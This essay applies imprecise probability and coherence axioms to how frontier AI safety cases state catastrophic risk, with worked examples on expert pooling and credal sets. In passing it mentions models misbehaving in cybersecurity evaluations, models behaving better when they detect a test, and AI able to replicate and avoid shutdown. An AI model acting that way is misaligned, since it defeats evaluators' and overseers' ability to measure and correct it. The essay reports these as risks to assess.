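# Sets of probabilities for catastrophic risk in frontier AI safety cases, and the axioms of coherence they must meet

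## What a safety case claims about catastrophic risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate in a stated setting. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation, where a developer usually writes one before a major decision, such as whether to build or license a system. Researchers, governments and AI companies are now working out how to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, where the harm may be a catastrophe of a kind that has never happened.

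A safety case's conclusion about catastrophic risk is hard to word because there is no record of AI catastrophes. An engineer who claims that a valve fails once in ten thousand uses can point to a record of valves, but an assessor who gives a probability of an AI catastrophe is reporting a judgement, and may well be unsure which number to give. Imprecise probability, a branch of probability theory, lets the assessor express that uncertainty by stating a set of probabilities instead of a single number. The theory has strict rules about which sets make sense, but how well those rules fit claims about AI catastrophe is an open question.

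### The parts of a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four components. The objective is the requirement the system must meet, for instance that some risk stays below a threshold. The argument is a hierarchy of claims which, if all true, imply that the system meets the objective. Evidence, such as test results or outside experts' reports, supports the claims. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, namely which model is used, behind which safeguards and by which users. The developer bears the burden of proof, since everyone involved assumes the system is unsafe until they are convinced otherwise by the argument. A reviewer inside or outside the company then checks the case before it goes to the decision-makers, perhaps a board of directors or a regulator.

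Safety cases spread after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had meant following design rules, which critics said did not push developers to think through the safety of the whole system. A safety case must instead address outcomes. Critics of safety cases argue that an adequate one is so hard to write and review that the format creates false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

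*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe" to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines them slightly differently, as structured rationales that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Only the second definition explicitly makes a claim about probability, and it gives no figure.

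The simplest argument for frontier AI is inability, meaning that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it acted to that end. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case of this kind for a model that anyone with an online account can use. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk because it lacks the capability for serious harm. The developer breaks this claim down into "red lines", which are dangerous capabilities the model must not have, and consults experts on where to draw them. Tests of the model's capabilities, called evaluations, must then show that it stays short of every line. Since people find ways to get more out of a model after its release, the case includes a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and another margin for further training. Once improvements use up the margin, the developer must write a new case.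 Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

An inability argument stops working once the model is capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. The developer then has to argue that safeguards will hold, or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause such harm. Each of these arguments can fail at several points. An inability argument, for example, fails if the experts drew a red line in the wrong place or if the testers did not bring out the model's full ability. Buhl and colleagues therefore want the developer to explain how confident it is in each claim, either in words or in numbers.

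### How developers word their conclusions

Under the sample objective in that sketch, the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million per year. A developer that has to meet such an objective needs an argument that concludes with a probability, or at least an upper bound on it. Most of the conclusions that Anthropic and OpenAI published in the second half of 2026 give neither.

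Some claims about catastrophic risk are binary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones. A yes-or-no claim is practical because safeguards can follow directly from it, but it leaves no room for doubt. Anthropic had expressed doubt three weeks earlier, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 drew the same line for those models and added that the company held the judgement "with some uncertainty".

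Other conclusions are verbal ratings. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developers intended) as "low" for Opus 5.5. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as "very low" and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. On 1 September, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to its own increased uncertainty after disclosures that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

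So on Anthropic's account, the company raised the rating because it had become less sure. That is a defensible reason, but a one-word scale cannot show uncertainty separately from the size of the risk. A reader who sees only "low" cannot tell whether the risk is small and Anthropic understands it well, or Anthropic understands it poorly and it may or may not be tiny.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, resembles a safety case in form: it has a threat model, eight numbered claims about misalignment, and a list of limitations. One claim is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Of the four claims that support it, two support "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely", so the conclusion is stronger than any one of its supports. This reasoning can be sound if the four lines of evidence are independent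 enough, but not if a single error affects several of them, for example if models behave better whenever they detect a test. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that such awareness of evaluations may be more common than it believes. The verbal labels alone are not enough to determine how strongly the four lines of evidence together support the conclusion.

Outside testers did not check this rating either. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 for capability testing before its release, and examined whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment properties or verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

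In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

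Under OpenAI's review procedure, 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone who did not write the safety case must look for holes in its argument and write a dissenting report with their own assessment of the risk. The training team has to answer the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the training run. The procedure can therefore produce two different assessments of one risk, and the veto amounts to a rule that the most worried reviewer prevails.

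By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process that it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that at each stage, from research to public release, the company evaluates whether its combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. This is again a yes-or-no question. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed a requirement of the same form. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to exceed a set capability limit. The limit would be based partly on a number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, but the adequacy of the safeguards would not be.

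There seems to be no published frontier safety case that reports a set of probabilities for catastrophe.

### Chance, ignorance and the single number

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely an event is. If several outcomes exclude one another and leave nothing out, their probabilities add up to 1. A gamble is a reward, positive or negative, whose size depends on which outcome turns out true. Its expected value is what one gets by multiplying each reward by the probability of its outcome and adding the results. Take a gamble that pays 1 unit if no catastrophe happens and costs 20 units if one does. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the expected value is

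(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 20 = 1 − 21*p*,

which is positive as long as *p* is below 1/21, or about 0.048. Deploying an AI system resembles a gamble of this sort, with far larger stakes and no agreed units in which to count them.

The same value of *p* can describe a well-measured chance or ignorance about that chance, and claims about AI catastrophe are much closer to the second case. Suppose one coin has been tossed ten thousand times and landed heads on half of them, while a second coin is bent, has never been tossed, and favors a side nobody knows. A sensible person might give one half as the probability of heads on the next toss of either coin. For the first coin, that answer describes a chance in the world, and a few more tosses will hardly change it, whereas for the second it describes ignorance about the chance, and ten tosses could change it a lot. A statistician can describe the second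 coin more fully by spreading probability over its possible biases, but the probability of heads on the next toss may still be one half.

Informed people can disagree widely about such a claim. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a study from April and May 2023 that recruited two groups of eleven people who disagreed strongly about AI. The "skeptics" were nine superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of skilled prediction, and two experts in the field, while the "concerned" participants were all experts in the field. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. At the start, the median skeptic gave a probability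 of 0.001 and the median concerned participant 0.25.

Eight weeks of reading and argument did little to close the gap. The final medians were 0.0012 for the skeptics and 0.20 for the concerned group. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain this, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups even agreed closely on a large part of the forecast, with the median skeptic putting the probability of powerful AI by 2100 at 90% and the median concerned participant putting it at 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the groups together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous capabilities in AI, such as the ability to replicate autonomously and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to remove only about 5% of the gap.

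Suppose that an assessor must now report one number. In the gamble above, the skeptics' initial figure of 0.001 gives an expected value of about 0.98, so one should accept, while the concerned group's 0.25 gives −4.25, so one should refuse. Averaging the two figures does not help much, because the answer depends on which average the assessor uses. The ordinary average is about 0.126, at which one should refuse, and the geometric average (the square root of their product) is about 0.016, at which one should accept. Both are respectable ways to average, and the choice between them has nothing to do with AI. Yet that choice would decide whether to take the gamble, and the reported number alone would not show which average was used.

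The study is a limited guide to safety cases. The researchers picked people for their disagreement, so the 250-fold gap is weak evidence about the spread of opinion at large. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports a gap of about eight to one in the larger forecasting tournament that preceded the study, where AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Both exercises also concern all of AI over most of a century, whereas a safety case concerns one system in one setting. Disagreement between two groups also differs from one person's ignorance, though a reviewer who has read both sides and can dismiss neither is in much the same position as the person with the bent coin.

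One of the skeptics raised a different objection, that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance because both are far too high. This is right for some decisions. If the loss in the gamble is 2,000 units instead of 20, both groups' figures give a negative expected value, so the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. Readers given only a single number can't tell whether the disagreement matters for the decision they face.

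### Three outcomes in one year of deployment

A small invented example makes the problem exact enough to work on. No developer has published these figures. A company plans to deploy a model for one year, and its assessor distinguishes three outcomes, exactly one of which will turn out true:

- N: no serious incident
- S: a serious but contained incident, say an AI agent that breaks into another firm's computers before staff shut it down
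- C: a catastrophe, with tens of thousands of deaths or damage on a similar scale

The assessor has incident logs and test results, and on their strength is willing to say that S has probability at most 0.05. Having studied how a contained incident might escalate, the assessor also judges that C is at most a tenth as likely as S. Meanwhile a colleague who worked separately on threat models has written a sentence into the draft safety case: the probability of C is at most 0.01. With *P* for probability, the three statements are

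*P*(S) ≤ 0.05,  *P*(C) ≤ *P*(S)/10,  *P*(C) ≤ 0.01.

None of the three judgements gives an exact probability, and the second only compares the probabilities of two events. Many assignments satisfy all three. One gives N, S and C the probabilities 0.97, 0.028 and 0.002; another gives them 0.9895, 0.01 and 0.0005. The assessor has no evidence that favours one of these over the other, and by reporting either in the safety case would claim knowledge that nobody at the company has. The alternative is to keep every assignment consistent with the judgements, a collection that the literature calls a credal set. May an assessor report a credal set in a safety case instead of a single number? If so, what conditions must the set, and the statements that define it, satisfy?

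## Convex sets of probabilities and how they differ from other models of uncertainty

### The set and its bounds

The credal set in the three-outcome example contains every probability distribution over N, S and C that the assessor's judgements allow. Two of these judgements, *P*(S) ≤ 0.05 and *P*(C) ≤ *P*(S)/10, are enough to fix it. On a graph, the distributions that satisfy them fill a triangle, whose corners give N, S and C the probabilities

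(1, 0, 0),  (0.95, 0.05, 0)  and  (0.945, 0.05, 0.005).

The colleague's judgement that C has probability at most 0.01 removes nothing from the triangle, because no distribution in it gives C more than 0.005.

The triangle is closed because it includes its edges, and convex because it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Judgements of this kind always produce convex sets, because each is a linear inequality, and when two distributions satisfy a linear inequality, every weighted average of them does too.

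The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Here C has bounds 0 and 0.005, S has 0 and 0.05, and N has 0.945 and 1. The bounds on an event determine the bounds on its negation:

upper *P*(A) = 1 − lower *P*(not A).

This relation, called conjugacy, holds because every member of the set gives A and not-A probabilities that add up to 1, so the member that makes A most probable also makes not-A least probable. Since N has lower probability 0.945, the upper probability of a serious incident, contained or not, is 1 − 0.945 = 0.055.

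The bounds carry less information than the set. A distribution that gives N, S and C the probabilities 0.995, 0 and 0.005 respects the upper and lower probability of every event in the example, but the assessor has ruled it out because it makes a catastrophe more likely than a contained incident. This lost information can affect a decision. A gamble that pays 1 unit if S happens and loses 10 units if C does has an expected value of *P*(S) − 10*P*(C), which is never negative in the triangle. A reader who knew only the bounds would have to allow for an expected value as low as −0.05. *Uncertainty measures* (Cuzzolin, 2021) points out that bounds on events cannot describe every credal set. A safety case should therefore state the judgements themselves and not only the range they imply for the probability of catastrophe.

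### Whether unclear evidence calls for a set

The main argument for credal sets has three premises: the evidence about some events does not single out one distribution, an opinion should be no more definite than the evidence behind it, and a single distribution is a fully definite opinion. If all three are true, an assessor with such evidence should keep every distribution consistent with it.

Philosophers disagree about whether rationality sometimes requires a set of probabilities or merely permits one, as Mahtani explains in *Imprecise Probabilities*. James Joyce thinks a set is sometimes required. In his view, somebody with slight evidence about whether it will snow in London on a New Year's Day years from now would be irrational to settle on a probability of exactly 0.35. A safety case needs only the weaker claim that rationality permits a set, since the question is whether an assessor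 may report one.

Some evidence seems too thin to single out one probability distribution. In an example by Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nothing in this evidence seems to favour a probability of 0.44 that the next item will be toothpaste over a probability of 0.21 or 0.78.

Precise Bayesians hold that a rational opinion is always a single distribution. They can point out that one distribution over an unknown chance also records how much evidence there is, in how far the probability would move with new results. If a statistician spreads probability evenly over every possible bias of the bent coin, ten heads in a row raise the probability of heads from one half to 11/12. For the coin already tossed ten thousand times, another ten heads raise the probability only to about 0.5005. Philosophers call this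 resistance to new evidence resiliency.

However, Joyce points out that the even spread gives a probability of 17/101 to fewer than 17 heads in a hundred tosses, slightly more than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. Anyone who adopts it must therefore prefer a bet on fewer than 17 heads to a bet on rolling a one, despite having no evidence about the coin.

An even spread also depends on how one describes the unknown quantity. This is an old difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates with the time that ice stays in clouds and the rate at which it falls. Suppose an assessor knows only that serious AI incidents will happen between once a year and once a century. Spreading probability evenly over the yearly rate, from 0.01 to 1, gives a probability of about 0.51 that incidents will happen more often than once every two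 years. Spreading it evenly over the average wait, from 1 to 100 years, gives about 0.01. Both spreads are attempts to express the same ignorance, and an assessor can keep both in a credal set instead of choosing between them.

Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, defends single probabilities without relying on the even spread. She argues that unclear evidence calls for uncertainty about which probability is rational, and that a person can be uncertain about this and still have a precise probability. Such a person can be unsure whether the evidence justifies betting on the coin over the die. Their probability of one half for heads describes how far they are disposed to rely on heads. They need not believe that the chance of heads is one half, so they are not claiming knowledge about the coin.

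Carr adds that even when it is indeterminate what someone is required to do, they are not thereby required to be indeterminate. In her example, somebody promises a lecturer £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers, and the lecturer turns up in trousers that are borderline neon yellow. It may be indeterminate whether the lecturer is owed the money, but the promise does not oblige anyone to pay indeterminately, perhaps by hiding £100 somewhere nearby.

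Carr also argues that the charge of arbitrariness applies to credal sets. If the evidence about the bag cannot single out 0.44, it can hardly single out the range from 0.2 to 0.8 over the range from 0.2 to 0.80001. One could avoid this by ruling out nothing unless one knows the chances, but people almost never know the chances, so nearly every opinion would become vacuous, with bounds of 0 and 1. One could instead blur the edges of the range by giving some probabilities more weight than others. Carr replies that these weights look just like a precise person's degrees of confidence in each candidate probability, and averaging with them gives a single number again.

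This objection applies to the running example, where an assessor who writes *P*(S) ≤ 0.05 has no special reason to prefer 0.05 to 0.051. But the bound need not be the exact limit of the assessor's opinion. Peter Walley, a statistician whose 1991 book shaped the field, usually treats a set of probabilities as an incomplete description of what someone believes. On that reading, 0.05 is a bound the assessor is willing to defend, and 0.051 would be equally honest but slightly less informative. Carr mentions this reading in a footnote and sets it aside, because she is arguing against the claim that rationality requires imprecise opinions. Walley's reading seems to be the right one for a safety case, which has to state what an assessor can support but does not have to describe everything the assessor believes.

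Carr's own proposal gives an assessor little to report because, by her account, it does not and should not say which precise probability is rational when the evidence is unclear. An assessor who followed it could publish a number and warn that it may not be the rational one. A regulator would then want to know which other numbers might be rational, and the answer would look much like a credal set.

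Precise probabilities are easier to check for accuracy than sets are. The usual scoring rules compare a forecaster's number with what happened, and Mahtani finds no consensus on how to extend them to sets. A regulator could therefore use standard rules to score assessors' single probabilities for minor incidents, but would have no agreed way to score ranges. In *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, Schoenfield (2017) argues that, given some plausible constraints on how to measure accuracy, anyone who bases rationality on accuracy must deny that rationality ever requires a set, and will find it hard to show that it even permits one. *Imprecise Epistemic Values and Imprecise Credences* counters that such arguments fail if a set represents an indeterminate opinion.

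### Missing preferences and Ellsberg's urn

Another argument for sets starts from preferences. A person can sometimes reasonably have no preference between two options without being indifferent between them, and a single distribution cannot represent that state. If one option is slightly improved, someone who was indifferent will now prefer it, whereas someone who cannot compare the two may still have no preference.

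The earlier gamble wins 1 unit if there is no catastrophe and loses 20 if there is. For a reviewer who rules out no probability between the skeptics' 0.001 and the concerned group's 0.25, its expected value ranges from −4.25 to about 0.98. Adding 0.1 units to every payoff changes the range to −4.15 to about 1.08, and the reviewer still can't say whether the gamble is better than refusing it. A reviewer with the single probability 1/21 would be indifferent between the original gamble and refusing it, and would prefer the improved gamble however small the amount added.

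A precise Bayesian may respond that people must eventually choose, and that their choice reveals what they prefer. But this response overlooks how people react to small improvements, which is also a fact about their choices. The precise Bayesian may instead blame the missing preference on limited time and computing power, and say that an ideal reasoner would have one. For catastrophes, though, the problem seems to be missing evidence. An assessor could not learn how often contained incidents escalate by doing more calculations with the same incident logs.

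Daniel Ellsberg made a related case with an urn of 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both preferences if people maximise their expected winnings. The first preference implies that red is more probable than blue, and the second implies the reverse, because yellow wins under either bet. A credal set that fixes red at 1/3 and lets blue range from 0 to 2/3 can fit both preferences if people value each bet at its lowest expected value over the set. Red is then worth 1/3 and blue 0, while "blue or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" 1/3.

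Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, called such behaviour "deliberate and orderly", and described people who act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates, without expecting the very worst. Precise Bayesians explain the pattern differently. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people apply a rule of thumb from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet may well have rigged it. A precise model that includes this suspicion also produces the pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some experiments suggest that the pattern is rarer than most researchers assume. The urn example is good evidence that many people treat known and unknown chances differently, and it shows that a set can represent this, but we cannot tell from people's choices whether they are right to do so.

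### What convexity changes

A set that comes from linear inequalities is convex automatically, but a set that comes from experts' opinions may not be. Suppose that a safety case relies on two barriers, say a filter on the model's outputs and a monitor that can shut the model down. Expert 1 holds that each barrier fails with probability 0.1, independently of the other, so both fail with probability 0.01. Expert 2 also thinks that they fail independently, but with probability 0.5 each, so both fail with probability 0.25. To make the set convex, an assessor must add every average of the two opinions, including the equal mixture. In the mixture, each barrier fails with probability 0.3, and both fail with probability

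(0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13.

If the barriers were independent, the probability that both fail would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The mixture is therefore inconsistent with independence, the one thing the experts agree on.

The dependence makes sense for somebody who thinks either expert may be right. Learning that the filter has failed would be evidence for expert 2's view, and would raise the probability that the monitor fails from 0.3 to about 0.43. But an assessor who only wants to record two opinions, without saying how likely each is to be correct, has no such reason to include the mixture.

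Adding mixtures of the two distributions to the set does not change the bounds. The joint failure probability still ranges from 0.01 to 0.25, because every mixture gives a value between those two. The same is true of any gamble, because its expected value under an average of two distributions is the average of its expected values under each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* notes that different sets can produce the same bounds on gambles.

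For a single distribution, two barriers are independent if learning about one does not change the probabilities for the other or, equivalently, if their joint probabilities are the products of their individual probabilities. *Independence Concepts for Convex Sets of Probabilities* finds that the corresponding definitions for convex sets are related but not equivalent. One common compromise, "strong independence", in effect requires the barriers to be independent only at the corners of the set, where the experts' own opinions lie. Anyone who reports a convex set in a safety case and also claims independence has to say which definition they are using.

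Convexity can also change which options an assessor may choose. Suppose that launching a model is worth 1 if the model is safe and 0 if it isn't, that withdrawing it is worth the reverse, and that a limited release is worth 0.6 either way. The expected values are:

| Probability of "safe" | Launch | Limited release | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
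| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

One decision rule permits any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. If the set contains only 0.1 and 0.9, the rule permits launch and withdrawal but not limited release. If the set is convex, it also contains every value between 0.1 and 0.9, and the rule permits limited release because it is best between 0.4 and 0.6. When there are only two options, adding the values in between does not change what the rule permits. For example, if the options are launch and limited release, the rule already permits limited release because it is best at 0.1. *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, shows that with larger menus, choices under this rule can distinguish any two sets of probabilities.

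An assessor might have only the two probabilities in mind, for example if one theory of how the model was trained implies 0.9 and the only rival theory implies 0.1. A rule that forbids the cautious middle option for that reason seems hard to defend in a safety review. This is a reason to prefer convex sets here, provided that the experts' separate claims about independence are still recorded.

### Ranges that are not credal sets

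An interval such as "0 to 0.003" in a safety case could be a confidence interval. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, statisticians can give an upper 95% confidence limit of about 0.003 for its chance of failing a test. The 95% means that the method gives a limit above the true chance in at least 95% of the cases where someone uses it. It does not mean that this particular interval contains the true chance with probability 0.95. Raising the confidence level to 99% raises the limit to about 0.0046, although the evidence has not changed. A credal set has no confidence level, and it excludes all probabilities outside it. To turn the interval into a credal set for deployment, an assessor would have to add judgements, above all that the tests resemble deployment. For a catastrophe that has never occurred, there are no repeated trials from which to calculate a confidence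 interval.

A second-order distribution, such as a uniform distribution over a coin's possible biases, assigns probabilities to the possible values of a chance. It lets an assessor say that the chance of a catastrophe is probably below 0.001, which a credal set cannot express. Carr counts this against credal sets, which only include or exclude each possible chance. But the weights in a second-order distribution need support too, and a decision by expected value uses only the weighted average of the chances. An assessor who has some evidence about the weights, but not enough to fix them, can use a set of second-order distributions.

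Dempster-Shafer theory measures the weight of evidence. Suppose a friend who is right about such things 60% of the time tells you it will snow. You then have evidence of weight 0.6 for snow and none against it, as Mahtani shows with a similar case. The remaining 0.4 goes to the uninformative claim that it will either snow or not, rather than to the claim that it won't. Belief in an event is the total weight of the evidence that implies it, here 0.6. Plausibility is 1 minus the belief in the event's negation, here 1. If you know nothing about a coin, your belief in heads and your belief in tails are both 0.

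Belief and plausibility behave much like lower and upper probabilities. A belief function is a special kind of lower probability, and its bounds always define a set of probability distributions. The two theories differ in how they combine evidence from more than one source.

### Combining experts

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes using belief and plausibility to discuss AI risk. He describes each expert's view with a triplet of numbers that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe, certainty that there will not be one, and ignorance. In his first example, you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. The triplet for a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], so belief in a star is 1/6 and plausibility is 4/6. A credal set for this die would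 have the same bounds, because between one and four of its sides may carry a star.

Lohn applies the triplets to the two groups in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues. The skeptics might hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same belief in catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it. Lohn recovers the published figures of 0.001 and 0.25 by dividing certainty of catastrophe by the sum of the two certainties. Leaving ignorance out in this way is a strong convention. Read as bounds, the triplets give ranges of 0.0005 to 0.5005 for the skeptics and 0.0005 to 0.9985 for the concerned group, with no reason to prefer the published figure to other values in either range. Lohn presents the triplets only as a mathematical possibility, and thinks the groups' stated reasons point to different levels of belief.

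He then combines the judgments of two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. The result depends heavily on whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen or ignorance. If they represent certainty, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the experts' figures gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The other products, 0.12 and 0.17, add up to a conflict of 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives the triplet [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] and a plausibility of 0.32. If the remainders represent ignorance, there is no conflict, and both rules give a belief of 0.32 and a plausibility of 1.

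A credal set treats the experts' figures as probabilities and keeps their convex hull, which is every value from one figure to the other. Pooling merges the figures into one, by either averaging or logarithmic pooling. Logarithmic pooling raises each expert's probability for an outcome to a power that serves as that expert's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1 across outcomes. Lohn calculates the table's figures for Dempster's and Yager's rules, and the others are arithmetic on the same two numbers.

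| Method | Remaining 85% and 80% | Result for catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | probability of no catastrophe | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| Ordinary average | probability of no catastrophe | 0.175 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | probability of no catastrophe | 0.174 |
| Dempster's rule | certainty of no catastrophe | 0.042 |
| Yager's rule | certainty of no catastrophe | belief 0.03, plausibility 0.32 |
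| Dempster's or Yager's rule | ignorance | belief 0.32, plausibility 1 |

The pools nearly agree here, but they differ for the two barriers. Ordinary averaging gives a probability of 0.13 that both fail. Logarithmic pooling preserves the independence that both experts assert, and gives 0.25 for each barrier and 0.0625 for both. A safety case that reported only one of these figures for joint failure would hide the range of the experts' own estimates, from 0.01 to 0.25.

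Dempster's rule gives 0.042, which is below both experts' figures, because it treats each expert as an independent source of evidence against catastrophe. Lohn notes that Bayes' theorem gives the same answer, but this assumes that catastrophe and no catastrophe were equally likely beforehand. If both experts had started at 1%, and independent evidence had then raised one to 15% and the other to 20%, Bayes' theorem would give a combined probability of about 0.81. So when experts hold separate evidence, the right answer can lie far above or below the hull, and a credal set built from their final figures alone would be misleading.

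Lohn warns that it is not always appropriate to treat belief and plausibility as bounds on probability, because combining conflicting evidence can break that interpretation. He also acknowledges that the combination rules can give paradoxical results. A famous example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh can be recast with the outcomes N, S and C. One expert gives 0.99 to N and 0.01 to C, while another gives 0.99 to S and 0.01 to C. C is the only outcome to which both give any probability, so Dempster's rule makes a catastrophe certain, although both experts consider it very unlikely. Every distribution in the convex hull of the two experts' distributions gives C a probability of exactly 0.01.

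Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling over Dempster's and Yager's rules when experts interpret the same evidence differently, and the logarithmic pool here stays within the hull. Reviewers of a safety case are usually in that position, because they read the same evaluations and argument. The hull then represents their disagreement fairly, but a narrow hull is weak evidence that the risk is well understood, because two reviewers who rely on the same flawed test may report 0.15 and 0.20 and both be badly wrong.

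## Acceptable gambles and the coherence axioms

The probabilities in a single distribution must be non-negative and add up to 1. The coherence test for a credal set, and for the judgements that define it, starts from gambles. The assessor names some gambles they would accept, and a few axioms determine which others they must then accept or refuse. The probabilities are derived from the accepted gambles.

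Bruno de Finetti developed this approach for precise probabilities. He treated the expected value of a gamble as the price a person considers fair, at which they would as readily buy the gamble as sell it, and he derived the laws of probability from the single requirement that such prices be consistent with one another. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, trace how the approach was extended to indeterminate probabilities. The statistician Smith suggested the extension, and Peter Williams made it precise in the 1970s. Williams asked people only whether they would accept a given gamble, rather than what price they considered fair. His work went largely unnoticed until Walley built his own theory on it.

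### Four axioms

In the three-outcome example, a gamble is a list of three rewards, one each for N, S and C. The simplest gamble is a bet on an event A, written I_A, which gives a reward of 1 unit if A happens and nothing otherwise, so I_C has the rewards (0, 0, 1). Accepting a gamble means committing to take whatever reward or loss it brings.

The units measure utility, and twice as many units are worth twice as much. Doubling a large sum of money does not double its utility, so Walley suggests using lottery tickets for a fixed prize as the units, since each extra ticket adds the same amount to the chance of winning.

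Let R be the set of all gambles that an assessor accepts. Write X ≥ 0 if the gamble X does not lose in any outcome, and X ≤ 0 if it does not gain in any. De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of Models versus Models of Symmetry*, give four axioms for R:

- Reject any gamble that can lose and cannot gain. If X ≤ 0 and X is not zero everywhere, X is not in R.
- Accept any gamble that cannot lose. If X ≥ 0, X is in R.
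- Accept positive multiples of accepted gambles. If X is in R and λ > 0, λX is in R.
- Accept sums of accepted gambles. If X and Y are in R, X + Y is in R.

An assessor who broke the rejection axiom might accept −I_C, which means losing 1 unit if a catastrophe occurs and getting nothing in return. The axioms on multiples and sums follow from the choice of units. If utility is linear in those units, ten times an acceptable gamble is still acceptable, and two acceptable gambles are acceptable together. Both axioms are harder to defend when the stakes are catastrophic.

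Together, the axioms imply that an assessor who accepts X must also accept any gamble Y that pays at least as much in every outcome. The difference Y − X cannot lose, so it is acceptable. Y is the sum of X and Y − X, so it is acceptable too.

The smallest set that satisfies all four axioms contains only the gambles that cannot lose. De Cooman and Miranda take this set to represent complete ignorance. An assessor with no information about N, S and C would accept I_C as a gift, but would pay nothing for it and would not sell it for less than 1 unit. Anything more definite in a safety case has to come from the assessor's judgements, because the axioms contain no information about AI.

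This version of the axioms counts the zero gamble, which pays nothing in any outcome, as acceptable. De Cooman and Miranda regard its inclusion as a mathematical convention. Many recent authors use a stricter version that excludes it. *A Desirability-Based Axiomatisation for Coherent Choice Functions* (De Bock and de Cooman, 2018) calls a gamble desirable if the assessor strictly prefers it to not gambling, which rules out the zero gamble because it is equivalent to not gambling.

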